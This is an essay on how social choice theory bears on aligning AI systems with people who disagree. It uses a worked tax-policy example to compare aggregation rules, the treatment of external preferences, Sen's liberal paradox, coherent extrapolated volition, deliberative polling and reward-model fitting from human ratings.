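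Models of human choice used in AI training seem to offer another way to measure how strongly people hold a preference. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the common assumption that people choose more consistently when the difference in utility is larger. In its formula, a person picks the better option about 73 per cent of the time if the difference is 1 and 98 per cent of the time if it is 4. But consistency is a doubtful measure of conviction, because a person with a mild but clear preference for lower taxes might choose the same way every time, while someone who cares deeply about both poverty and liberty might waver. Asking people how strongly they feel invites exaggeration, though some voting schemes limit this by giving people who vote strongly on one issue less influence on others.

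Arrow concluded that comparisons of utility between people are meaningless. Lehtinen, in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that they are legitimate when judging voting rules. Lehtinen has a point. A ministry that uses majority rule gives a mild preference the same weight as a strong one, and anyone who defends the result as best for people overall is assuming that everyone has about the same amount at stake, which is itself a comparison between people.

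### Harsanyi's theorem

By the 1950s many economists had given up on adding utilities. John Harsanyi revived the idea in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). His aggregation theorem is about prospects, which are gambles with known probabilities, and it has three conditions:

- Each person's preferences between prospects follow expected utility theory. As Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, puts it formally, some utility function exists such that the person prefers whichever prospect has the higher expected utility.
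- Society's preferences between prospects follow expected utility theory too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society.

If all three hold, society's utility must be a weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights.

The theorem gives the ministry a reason to add utilities but doesn't determine the weights. If everyone counts equally, Middle wins. If each libertarian counts four times, Low tax wins, and if each counts for a quarter, High tax wins. All three weightings meet Harsanyi's conditions.

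Wojtowicz and colleagues cite the theorem to justify considering only weighted sums, and they treat who sets the weights as a separate question of governance. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, suggest that the public should decide the weights given to different groups, perhaps through a deliberative council advised by experts. That would be more open than letting a programmer set the weights. But a vote on the weights needs its own aggregation rule, and under majority rule the 55 egalitarians could choose weights that guarantee High tax.

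The conditions are also open to dispute. Expected utility theory requires continuity, which *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* states in plain terms. If a libertarian prefers Low tax to Middle and Middle to High, she must be willing to risk High tax rather than accept Middle at some probability of Low tax short of certainty. A person who thinks nothing could justify the risk of forced labour violates this condition.

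Another objection, from Sen, is that Harsanyi's utilities represent choices between gambles, so they may not measure how much good a policy does someone. Two people might benefit equally from Middle but score it differently because one is more cautious about risk. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) reply by adding assumptions to the theorem that give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning. Someone who accepts only Harsanyi's original conditions can still reject that interpretation.

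### Protecting the worst-off

The worst-off rule chooses Middle because the lowest score under it is the libertarians' 2, while High tax and Low tax each leave some group with 0. The size of the group makes no difference, so a single libertarian among 100 people would rule out High tax.

"Worst-off" here means least satisfied with the policy, so the worst-off person may be a rich libertarian. Rawls's similar principle is about income and other resources, and High tax might well be the best policy for the poorest people. A ministry that adopted the worst-off rule to protect the poor could end up protecting whoever objected most.

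The worst-off rule also requires comparing how well off people are under each policy, whereas the sum requires comparing how much they gain or lose between policies. Adding 5 to every score an egalitarian gives raises each policy's total by 275, so the sum still favours Middle. But the worst-off rule switches to Low tax, where the lowest score is now 5. Multiplying the libertarians' scores by four changes the winner under the sum but not under the worst-off rule.

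A less extreme rule maximises the sum but doesn't let anyone fall below a floor. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, in their model, this is the same as maximising a weighted sum that gives extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the society with 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, a floor of 1 rules out everything except Middle. Counting each egalitarian slightly more than 2.25 times would also lead to Middle.

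They also tried the approach on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared language model responses. Maximising the plain sum left some annotators worse off than if the model had chosen between responses at random. The floors prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. A few annotators with unusual preferences accounted for most of that drop.

### Letting a random person decide

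Drawing one person at random gives expected utilities of 7.25 for egalitarians, 5.7 for meritocrats and 2.5 for libertarians. Under Middle, the same groups get 7, 10 and 2. Egalitarians and libertarians do slightly better with the draw, and meritocrats do much worse. The draw's average total is about 591, lower than the total for either Middle or High tax.

The main advantage is that no one can gain by lying, because a person's choice matters only if the draw picks her, and then she does best by naming her real favourite. Minorities also have a chance of getting their way in proportion to their size, whereas under majority rule the 20 libertarians have none.

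However, the draw does not depend on how strongly people feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that it does worst when a small group feels very strongly and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, and that there is no general limit to how far it can fall short of the best total. If the libertarians feel four times as strongly, the draw yields about 741 on average, compared with 925 for Low tax. The losses were limited in the four sets of real preferences they examined, which covered kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language model responses. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt. Disagreement about redistribution is more like the trolley and language model data, where people wanted opposite things.

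Giving every group a fair chance does not guarantee an acceptable result. Tossing a coin between High tax and Low tax gives the three groups expected utilities of 5, 4.5 and 5. The lowest of these is more than twice what the least satisfied group gets under Middle, but some group gets 0 whichever way the coin lands. Under Harsanyi's conditions, the value of a gamble is the average of the values of its outcomes, so society cannot prefer the toss to both High tax and Low tax. Anyone who thinks the toss is fairer than imposing either tax must therefore deny that society's preferences should follow expected utility theory.

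The objection is weaker for decisions that come up often. Over 100 separate draws, libertarians would decide about 20. But a single draw might set a national tax rate for years, with a one in five chance of Low tax, even though 80 of the 100 people prefer Middle to it.

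## Whether preferences about other people's money and conduct should count

Majority rule, the utilitarian sum, the worst-off rule and the random draw all use people's preferences regardless of what they are about. An egalitarian's wish for a bigger pension counts, and so does her wish that bankers have less. Some philosophers and economists think a fair procedure should ignore her wish about the bankers. It is an external preference, meaning one about what other people have or do, whereas a personal preference is about one's own life.

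Excluding external preferences would remove most of what the finance ministry wanted to learn. A wish for a more equal society is largely about other people, and so is a wish that nobody be taxed by force. The fairness views in the spectator experiments are entirely external, since the spectators received none of the money.

### Dworkin and double counting

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences from external ones in 1977. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, retells his example of a state law school that excludes black applicants. A white applicant might favour the policy because it improves his own chances, a personal preference, or because he has contempt for black people, an external one. Dworkin argued that the only defensible utilitarianism would count personal preferences and ignore external ones.

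Dworkin argued that adding up utilities appeals to people because it treats everyone's wishes as equal, and that external preferences, which are preferences about what other people get or do, undermine this equality. Suppose a grant is worth 6 to Carla and 5 to Dev, so the sum favours Carla. If two of Dev's neighbours are fond of him and each adds 1 for his sake, Dev wins by 7 to 6 because he is more popular, although neither neighbour gains any money. Dworkin called this a form of double counting.

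H. L. A. Hart replied that ignoring the neighbours' wishes would be undercounting, since it denies them the weight that other people's wishes get. Chang accepts that the charge of double counting begs the question, and Dworkin later said that he meant the phrase to summarise his argument, not to make it.

Dworkin's fuller argument is that some external preferences contain a theory about whose interests matter. A Nazi who wants Jews to have less because they are Jewish holds such a theory, and it contradicts the utilitarian premise that everyone's interests count equally. Dworkin therefore thought a utilitarian could not treat this preference as just another taste. Chang points out that this reasoning excludes many other preferences. Rawls's theory of justice also competes with utilitarianism, so a utilitarian would have to ignore preferences based on it, as well as those based on the belief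 that taxation wrongs people.

A person can think a theory false and still count its believers' preferences without strictly contradicting themselves. Chang objects that a utilitarian who does this would sacrifice some people's interests to a doctrine she rejects, simply because it is popular. This is a good objection against a committed utilitarian, but it is weaker against a ministry looking for terms that egalitarians and libertarians can both accept, because the ministry has not declared either doctrine false.

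### Malice, envy and laundered preferences

Harsanyi, whose theorem supports adding utilities, at first proposed a narrower exclusion. In an essay reprinted in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams, 1982), he excluded "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice". He argued that our duties to others rest on general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another out of spite. He still counted people's special concern for family and friends, which Dworkin would exclude. By 1988 he had decided to exclude all external preferences.

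Bernard Williams gave the standard example of why it seems necessary to exclude some preferences. A prejudiced majority finds it unpleasant merely to know that a small minority lives among them. If expelling 10 people costs each of them 60 units of utility and gives 1,000 others 1 unit each, expulsion produces a gain of 1,000 units and a loss of only 600. Giving prejudice half weight would protect the minority here, but not if the majority were 2,000. Chang therefore favours ignoring such preferences altogether. R. M. Hare defended utilitarianism by calling cases like this unrealistic, but prejudice could more plausibly decide a close question about immigration or segregation.

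The political philosopher Robert Goodin calls removing objectionable preferences "laundering", and a rule that removes them before the rest are added up an "input filter". In *Laundering preferences* (2010, first published in 1986), Goodin argues that a calculation based only on utilities does not distinguish the benefit of feeding a starving man from the benefit of indulging his sadism. He also argues that the decision to aggregate preferences affects which ones can count. If we add them up out of equal concern for everyone, a preference that denies someone equal concern conflicts with our reason for doing so.

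Harsanyi's narrower filter would require the ministry to judge motives, which ballots don't show. A person might vote for High tax out of envy or because she thinks large inequalities are unjust, and for Low tax because she despises people on benefits or because she objects to compulsion. Opponents in tax debates already accuse each other of envy and callousness, and a system that discounted votes on these grounds would be taking sides in that argument.

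### What the filter does to the example society

Dworkin's broader filter requires splitting each person's utility into a personal part and an external part, though it does not require judging motives. Suppose egalitarians in the example society tend to gain from transfers, libertarians tend to pay for them, and meritocrats do equally well under every policy. In the table, the first number in each group's row is the personal part of one member's utility and the second is the external part.

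| Group | People | High tax | Middle | Low tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarians | 55 | 4 + 6 | 3 + 4 | 1 − 1 |
| Meritocrats | 25 | 5 − 1 | 5 + 5 | 5 + 0 |
| Libertarians | 20 | 1 − 1 | 3 − 1 | 5 + 5 |
| Total, all preferences | 100 | 650 | 675 | 325 |
| Total, personal preferences only | 100 | 365 | 350 | 280 |

High tax replaces Middle as the winner when external preferences are removed. The egalitarians get their favourite policy even though the filter excludes their convictions too. The meritocrats lose most of their influence because they preferred Middle only for its fairness and now count as indifferent. If external preferences were discounted instead of excluded, High tax would still win unless they counted for more than 37.5 per cent of their full strength.

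In the society with 55 libertarians and 20 egalitarians, Low tax wins with or without the filter, although the filter cuts its lead over Middle from 175 to 70. The filter favours the policy that best serves people's own interests in total, whether its taxes are high or low. People disagree about whether to judge a tax system by that standard.

People can also dispute which preferences are personal. A libertarian can say that her objection to being forced to pay is personal because the coercion happens to her. If the ministry agrees and counts the libertarians' full scores of 0, 2 and 10, but only the personal parts of everyone else's, Low tax wins with 380 against 345 for High tax and 330 for Middle. An egalitarian can reply that living among equals is part of how her own life goes. If the ministry accepts that claim and rejects the libertarians', High tax wins easily. Any of the three policies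 can therefore win, depending on what the ministry counts as personal, even if nobody changes their mind.

Dworkin would ignore a person's wish to consume less so that others can have more, because it depends on a view about others. Chang objects that a planner who followed this rule would regard an ascetic's frugality as a distortion and try to get her to consume more. Chang would instead count people's moral convictions about how to live their own lives and ignore those about how others should live.

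That works for charity, but a tax takes money from everyone at once. Mori (2026), in *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences*, begins with a wealthy voter who supports a more progressive tax at her own expense. On Chang's version, the ministry should count her willingness to give up her own money but not her wish that her neighbours give up theirs. The ministry can't tell from her vote how much each of these motivated her.

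### Why a system may be unable to find the personal part

More data of the same kind would not solve this. To learn what someone wants for herself, a system needs to compare options that change only her situation or only other people's. National tax policies usually change both. Mori shows that when the possible outcomes allow too few comparisons that isolate one or the other, several ways of separating a person's preferences about her own situation from those about other people's fit her overall preferences equally well. These can imply different answers about which outcome is best for her.

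In the example, an egalitarian scores the three tax policies at 10, 7 and 0. The personal parts of those scores could be 4, 3 and 1, in which case she gains from transfers. They could equally be 1, 3 and 5, with external parts of 9, 4 and −5, in which case she is a rich woman voting against her own interests. She ranks the policies the same way in both cases.

A ministry trying to separate what a taxpayer wants for herself from what she wants for others could look at her income, or ask her to imagine that only her own tax bill changed. But income is a poor guide to how much she minds being compelled, and people may answer hypothetical questions strategically. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) warns that the preferences developers collect may be self-regarding, social or a mixture, so their sum need not reflect people's welfare. A reward model trained on comparisons of answers about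 tax has this problem, because annotators pick the answer they prefer without saying whose interests they had in mind.

### Counting views about others as weights

Mori proposes a limited role for external preferences. The proposal assumes individual sovereignty, which means that if two options differ only in what happens to one person, society should rank them as she does. Suppose also that society's preferences follow expected utility theory and that each person's concern for herself can be separated from her concern for others. Mori proves that society must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's self-regarding utilities. Their views about others can affect only the weights.

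One way to set the weights is to average people's judgments of how much one person's gain is worth relative to another's. Suppose three people compare an improvement in a poor man's life with an improvement in a rich man's. One thinks the poor man's improvement is worth four times as much, another thinks it is worth twice as much, and the third thinks the two are worth the same. Mori uses the geometric mean, which here is the cube root of 4 × 2 × 1, or 2, so the poor man's improvement counts twice as much as the rich man's.

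In the example society, weights could reverse the effect of the filter. If each libertarian's personal utility counted 1.5 times and everyone else's once, Middle would beat High tax by 380 to 375. Mori acknowledges a serious risk that people's prejudices would also enter the weights, and that someone with many friends might count for more than someone with few. The averaging also assumes that everyone cares at least a little about everyone else and agrees with each person about what is good for her. A libertarian who objects to the act of taking, whoever gains or loses, cannot express that objection as a weight.

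Eden and Piacquadio (2025), in *The ethical mirror*, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They start from the Pareto principle that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too, and show that a social ranking that respects it must closely mirror people's ethical views. How much people dislike inequality among strangers puts tight limits on how much society may dislike it, and if people are paternalistic about each other's choices, society must be too. The result is less surprising given that a society of 100 has one personal preference and up to 99 external ones about each person's income.

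The spectator experiments are central evidence for tax policy on this approach and irrelevant on Dworkin's. On Mori's, they could at most help set the weights. Mori avoids Eden and Piacquadio's conclusion only by giving up the Pareto principle. That principle is harder to reject than it may seem, because rejecting it means sometimes choosing an option that everyone likes less.

### Sen's liberal paradox

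Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the Pareto principle can conflict with even a very small amount of personal liberty. His theorem keeps two of Arrow's conditions, unrestricted domain and the Pareto principle, and adds minimal liberalism, which requires that at least two people each have a private sphere, where their own preference settles the choice between at least one pair of options.

Sen proved that no rule can meet all three and always identify a best option. In his example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, a prude and a man Sen calls lewd. The prude would prefer that nobody read the book, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the thought of the prude's discomfort. His second choice is to read it himself.

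| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Lewd man | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Whether the lewd man reads the book or nobody does is his own business, and he would rather read it, so "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". Whether the prude reads it or nobody does is the prude's business, and he would rather not, so "nobody reads it" ranks above "the prude reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so the Pareto principle puts "the prude reads it" above "the lewd man reads it". These rankings form a cycle in which every option ranks below another, so no option is best under the rule.

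The problem also arises when the two private spheres share no option. Suppose one person decides between a and b, and another between c and d. If the first ranks the options d, a, b, c from best to worst and the second ranks them b, c, d, a, their private choices put a above b and c above d. Both also prefer b to c and d to a, so the combined ranking is again circular.

The paradox arises only if people agree on an option for meddlesome reasons. It does not arise among the three tax policies in the example society, because people disagree about which of any two is better. It could arise over separable decisions about money, such as who joins a commune that pools its income, if people cared more about their neighbours' choices than their own.

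Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies the theorem to language models trained on human ratings and concludes that no such model can be democratically aligned with everyone's private ethical preferences, so developers should build models for particular groups instead. In the paper's example, two raters rank three statements about a political party. One ranks a neutral statement first, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other ranks "not fascist" first, then the neutral statement, then "fascist".

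These rankings do not produce Sen's conflict. If the first rater decides between neutral and "fascist" and the second between "not fascist" and neutral, the resulting order from best to worst is "not fascist", neutral, "fascist". The only preference the raters share is for neutral over "fascist", which fits that order. A conflict would require both to prefer "fascist" to "not fascist". The theorem still applies to training on ratings, but it shows that some combinations of preferences produce a conflict, not that every model must violate someone's private preferences.

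### Rights as limits, trades or moves

Sen's own answer was to abandon the Pareto principle in some cases. Sen and Williams argue that a man's wish that a woman not read a book need not count for more than his wish about his own reading, even if his wish about hers is stronger. A learning system built on this view would need information about what each preference concerned as well as how strong it was, which again requires separating preferences about one's own life from preferences about other people's.

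Nozick treated rights as limits on the options. People exercise their rights first, which settles some facts about the world, and a social choice procedure then selects from the remaining options. The lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't, whatever both would prefer overall. For an AI system, this would mean constraints that no amount of preference data could override. Such constraints are attractive for reading and worship, where most people roughly agree on what is private. But if people have a right to keep all they earn, the ministry must rule out High tax and Middle, and if they have a right to subsistence, it may have to rule out Low tax. Someone has to choose the rights before the system can count preferences, and egalitarians and libertarians would choose differently.

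Allan Gibbard kept the Pareto principle but let people waive their rights. The two men could sign a contract under which the prude reads the book and the lewd man does not, and both would get something they prefer. Sen objected that personal rights then always give way to meddling. He also noted that the lewd man could hardly check that the prude had read the book, and that either man might refuse the deal because he believes in minding his own business. Chang answers that the meddling preference overrides only the personal preference of the same person, who has decided that it matters more to him. If either man refuses, they no longer both prefer the trade, so the Pareto principle does not require it.

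Chang's answer is persuasive for contracts, but it depends on real consent. An AI system would have to ask both men, because predicting that they would accept the trade does not obtain a waiver from either. Similarly, if a libertarian does have a right to her earnings, the ministry cannot treat it as waived just because 80 of the 100 people prefer Middle to Low tax.

Peter Gärdenfors, Robert Sugden and others have suggested that Sen misdescribes rights. On their view, a right is a permitted move in a game and does not guarantee its holder any particular ranking of outcomes. Suppose two neighbours may each paint their front door red or blue, and one wants the doors to match while the other wants them to differ. Whatever colours they choose, one of them would prefer to have painted their own door the other colour. Someone's right would therefore always be violated if having a right meant getting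 the better of the two outcomes that one's own paint could produce, but no one's right is violated if it means being free to choose the paint.

This view doesn't remove the conflict with the Pareto principle. The lewd man might still end up reading the book when both men would prefer that the prude read it, unless the game also permits contracts. But the view makes an AI system's task easier in private matters, because the system can leave a choice to the person who has the right to make it, without working out everyone's preferences about the result. For a compulsory tax, the ministry would still need to know the rules of the game. Egalitarians think those rules let a legislature tax some people to fund transfers to others, and libertarians think they don't.

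## Whether better information and reflection would end the disagreement

All the rules so far take people's views as they are. But some of those views rest on mistakes, and people might abandon others after a long argument with a good opponent. If egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians would agree once they had better information and more time to think, the finance ministry could pursue what they would eventually want instead of combining what they want now.

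The best-known proposal of this kind comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He asked what goal to give a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A respects his decision. Giving him box B respects what Yudkowsky calls his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. The full proposal extends this idea to everyone alive:

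1. The system models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs.
2. It corrects their factual errors. A voter who supports Low tax because she thinks most benefit claims are fraudulent would learn how many really are.
3. It gives each modelled person more time and ability to think.
4. It removes motives that people wish they didn't have. A man who is ashamed of his envy of the rich would choose a tax policy without it.
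5. It lets the modelled people influence each other, as they would if they had "grown up farther together".
6. It compares the resulting wishes and acts where they agree.

The fourth step resembles Goodin's laundering of preferences, except that each person's own standards determine which preferences to remove. The ministry would not have to declare envy illegitimate, and someone who was proud of their envy would keep it.

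Nobody knows how to build such a system, and Yudkowsky did not claim to. He named three things that should make the system less confident. Spread is how unpredictable a person's future wishes are, muddle is how much they contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now.

He also warned people not to do this to one another. In his view, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement stands, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. A ministry that imposed High tax because its model predicted that libertarians would come to accept it would be acting like that politician.

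### What happens to a minority

Yudkowsky writes that "coherence is not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak and confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10 per cent. He also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than making it happen, although the same essay later treats this rule as optional.

Better information and reflection would not guarantee protection for minorities. Yudkowsky calls it "a real possibility" that 80 per cent of people would vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent. He refused to add a bill of rights because the programmers would then be imposing their own morality, though he guessed that humanity's extrapolated wishes would produce one. As a safeguard, he allowed a "Last Judge", a person who could inspect the outcome and shut the system down but not change the outcome.

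In the essay, a reader who realises partway through the exchange that he is "a pure libertarian" objects that the system could coerce people. Yudkowsky replies that a system that starts from everyone's combined wishes can later let each person run their own affairs, if those wishes favour it, but a system that starts with individual control could never move the other way, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent. He concedes that he is still wrong if libertarianism is correct. If he later turned out to be among a 5 per cent minority whose views lead to pure libertarianism, he says his answer would be "the hell with it".

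This reply offers libertarians less than it seems to, because they get their freedom only if enough other people's extrapolated wishes favour it. The individual starting point is also not quite as permanent as Yudkowsky suggests, because people who control their own affairs can agree to pool some of that control. But they could not bind anyone who refused to join, so they could not recreate compulsory taxation this way.

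### Impose the majority's values, or do nothing

In online debates about the proposal, critics have argued that there is no value everyone would share after reflection. The system would then have to impose the majority's values on everyone else or do nothing, and doing nothing also favours some people over others.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea, answers that people can agree on some things without agreeing on everything. Nearly everyone might want protection from a hostile AI while disagreeing about pizza toppings, in which case the system should provide the protection and leave the toppings alone. People can each choose their own toppings, but they share a national tax rate, so somebody has to set it even if extrapolated wishes conflict. Arbital also considers two people who must share one kind of juice and have no favourite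 in common. It suggests choosing a juice that one likes and the other can tolerate, and deciding who gets their way by a coin flip or something similar, which still amounts to using an aggregation rule.

Arbital also argues that a small group with a strong objection could decide the outcome. Vegans could expect the system to protect animals, because most people would gain little from hurting animals once a superintelligence could meet their needs in other ways. The 20 libertarians in the example society are in a weaker position, because the egalitarians care a great deal about High tax.

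People can agree on rules for living together while disagreeing about goals. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program a number into an AI, but both might accept a system that works out the mass from the evidence. Similarly, egalitarians and libertarians might both accept free elections, independent courts and a ban on political violence, and each might expect to win the argument over tax under those rules.

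However, the scientists believe that the electron's mass has a correct value and that evidence can reveal it. A libertarian need not think that any procedure could reveal a right to tax her. Arbital acknowledges that people can agree on a method more easily before it has produced an answer. The example society lacks that advantage, because everybody can count the 55 egalitarians and predict the answer.

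### Correcting the facts

Yudkowsky expected better knowledge to bring people's wishes closer together, and it should rule out some tax policies. Suppose everyone learned that revenue falls once the top rate passes 70 per cent. Someone who wants a high tax to pay for benefits would then have no reason to support a rate of 80 per cent. But she and a libertarian could still disagree about every rate from zero to 70 per cent.

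In the spectator experiments, people who had the same facts about a bonus still divided it differently, so shared facts do not produce agreement by themselves. However, a quick choice about 6 dollars doesn't show what people would think after long reflection.

Better information can also make a compromise less likely. In the example society, Middle originally had the highest utilitarian total because the 25 meritocrats strongly preferred it. If everyone learned that wealth is mostly due to luck, and the meritocrats therefore adopted the egalitarians' scores, High tax, the libertarians' worst outcome, would win with 800 against 600 for Middle and 200 for Low tax. If everyone learned instead that wealth is mostly earned, and the meritocrats adopted the libertarians' scores, High tax would still win, with 550 against 475 for Middle and 450 for Low tax.

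### A weekend of deliberation

Nobody can observe extrapolated wishes, but researchers can run deliberative polls, in which they survey a random sample of people, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again.

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an experiment that brought 526 registered voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Participants read briefing material that experts with opposing views had checked, talked in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. They then privately rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without the briefing or the discussions, and their views hardly changed.

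Seven of the economic proposals had sharply divided the parties beforehand. The table gives the average ratings before and after the weekend.

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage from 7.25 to 15 dollars | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Pay public college tuition for those who can't afford it | 7.58 → 6.47 | 2.59 → 2.65 | 4.99 → 3.82 |
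| Tax the wealth of the richest every year | 8.16 → 7.33 | 3.83 → 3.91 | 4.33 → 3.42 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Cut corporate tax from 21 to 15 per cent | 2.50 → 1.57 | 5.77 → 3.45 | 3.27 → 1.88 |
| Repeal the estate tax | 3.33 → 3.27 | 5.66 → 5.42 | 2.33 → 2.15 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

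The average gap across the seven fell from 3.7 points to 2.7, so about three quarters of the disagreement remained. The changes on the estate tax and capital gains were too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who began at 0 or 10 moved closer together on all seven. They could only move inwards, but the narrowing was also significant when Fishkin and colleagues compared it with changes in the control group.

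The weekend moved some opinions to the left and others to the right. Democrats became less keen on the 15-dollar minimum wage and the bonds, and Republicans became less keen on the corporate tax cut. According to *America in One Room*, the organisers' summary, support among all participants fell from 54 to 39 per cent for the minimum wage and from 43 to 13 per cent for the bonds. Support for extending a tax credit for low earners to more middle-class workers rose from 73 to 81 per cent.

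Some of this movement probably came from learning facts. The average score on seven knowledge questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, and Democrats raised concerns about the national debt and about setting one minimum wage for places with different conditions. The disputes over inheritance and investment income, which barely moved, look more like disputes about what people deserve. But that is a guess made after seeing the results, and the partial narrowing on the wealth tax does not fit it well. The researchers compared political parties rather than fairness views, so we can't tell from the poll how much of each kind of disagreement disappeared.

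Information alone seems not to be enough to end the disagreement. Fishkin and colleagues report that when earlier deliberative polls separated the parts of the process, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. This supports Yudkowsky's decision to include people's influence on each other. Including that influence also makes the result depend on who takes part, and a designer would have to choose the participants.

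The changes may not last either. Fishkin and colleagues note that some effects faded. PolicyEd (2022), a public policy teaching website, asks students why participants "ultimately went back to their old views". Perhaps the weekend gave participants a clearer view, and everyday partisan pressure then changed it back. Or perhaps the friendly setting made them more agreeable than their considered convictions justified. A system trying to learn what people would want on reflection would need to know which explanation is right, but the survey answers do not show this.

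### Whether longer reflection would bring people together

Yudkowsky had far more reflection in mind than a long weekend allows. He argued that goodwill adds up across people because those who love everyone want much the same thing. Hatred cancels out, he thought, because people who hate each other want opposite things, as did Catholics and Protestants in Belfast who hated each other. This is a reasonable hope for tax policies that people support out of spite. It helps less when one person wants to help the poor and another wants nobody to be forced, since both may be acting from goodwill.

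*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, examines the hope of convergence in more detail. It accepts that many apparently moral disputes, such as some over euthanasia, are really about consequences, and that advanced AI could correct many errors of fact and logic. It also considers the spread of opposition to slavery and support for democracy as a sign that people's values are converging.

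Forethought doubts that these trends would continue until people agreed. People with different values all want health and wealth now, because both are useful for almost any purpose, but they may want different things once they have plenty. Past agreement also came partly from pressure. The Mormon Church gave up polygamy in 1890 after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Reflection may even increase disagreement, just as two walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are close after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

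Its main argument covers two cases. In the first, moral questions have correct answers that do not depend on what anyone thinks. Those answers may be so strange or demanding that people who learn them refuse to act on them. A rich man might keep his money even after becoming convinced that justice requires him to give most of it away. In the second case, there are no such answers, and people who begin with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have little reason to reach the same conclusions. One person might come to give great weight to the worst-off, and another to consent, without either making a mistake.

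The argument gives more reason to doubt that people would agree completely than to doubt that they would agree on a tax. Forethought asks whether people would agree closely enough to achieve nearly the best possible future, and it thinks small differences could prevent that. The ministry only needs people to accept one of three policies. Egalitarians and meritocrats could both come to prefer Middle while keeping different theories of fairness, but nothing in the deliberative poll suggests that libertarians would join them.

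### Compromise without agreement

Forethought puts more hope in compromise, through what it calls moral trade. If Annie cares most about recycling and Bob cares most about litter, Bob can agree to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both will think the world has improved. Such trades work best when people care about different things. Egalitarians and libertarians care about the same money, so they have less to trade.

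Some compromise may be possible, because many libertarians object to being forced to give rather than to giving. They could sign contracts to donate as much as High tax would have taken from them, and the egalitarians could exempt them from the tax in return. Libertarians usually accept that courts may enforce contracts. The poor would receive the same money, and the egalitarians would have no reason to accept less, since they could already win High tax by voting for it. Libertarians who object to losing the money at all would not sign and would still pay the tax.

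Bargaining also rewards threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can extract concessions by threatening to mistreat them. The problem can be much worse depending on what happens if the talks fail. A 2023 Arbital note, which credits Thomas Cederborg with the point, considers the case where a random draw would then pick a dictator. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use that power to create a hell for everyone else, and any of the other 99 per cent would choose the best outcome for all of the 99 per cent. If the best outcome is worth 1 to each of them and the hell is 100 times as bad, the draw is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to each. They would do slightly better by giving up everything in return for being left alone, which is worth 0.

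## What training on human ratings does to minority views

Companies that train language models collect ratings from people who disagree and train one model on all the ratings together. They usually use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model trained on the ratings guides the language model's further training. This process works much like a vote.

Suppose the finance ministry's system is a language model, and all 100 members of the example society rate its answers on how to tax income. Each answer argues for High tax, Middle or Low tax, and each rater prefers the answer whose policy they prefer. Real raters also reward clear writing and correct arithmetic, which this example ignores.

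### From ratings to scores

Reward models are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, which uses the gap between two answers' scores to predict the share of people who will prefer the higher-scoring one. If the gap is d, the predicted share is 1/(1 + e^−d). Equal scores mean a predicted even split, and a gap of 2 means a predicted share of 88 per cent.

For every recorded comparison, training adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−d), where d is the score of the answer the rater preferred minus the score of the other. The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred answer scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. Training adjusts the scores to minimize the total penalty.

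If every member of the example society compares all three pairs, the best-fitting scores are about 0.84 for Middle, 0.63 for High and 0 for Low. Only the differences between scores matter, so setting Low to 0 is arbitrary. The table compares the resulting predictions with what people said.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| High preferred to Middle | 55% | 45% |
| High preferred to Low | 55% | 65% |
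| Middle preferred to Low | 80% | 70% |

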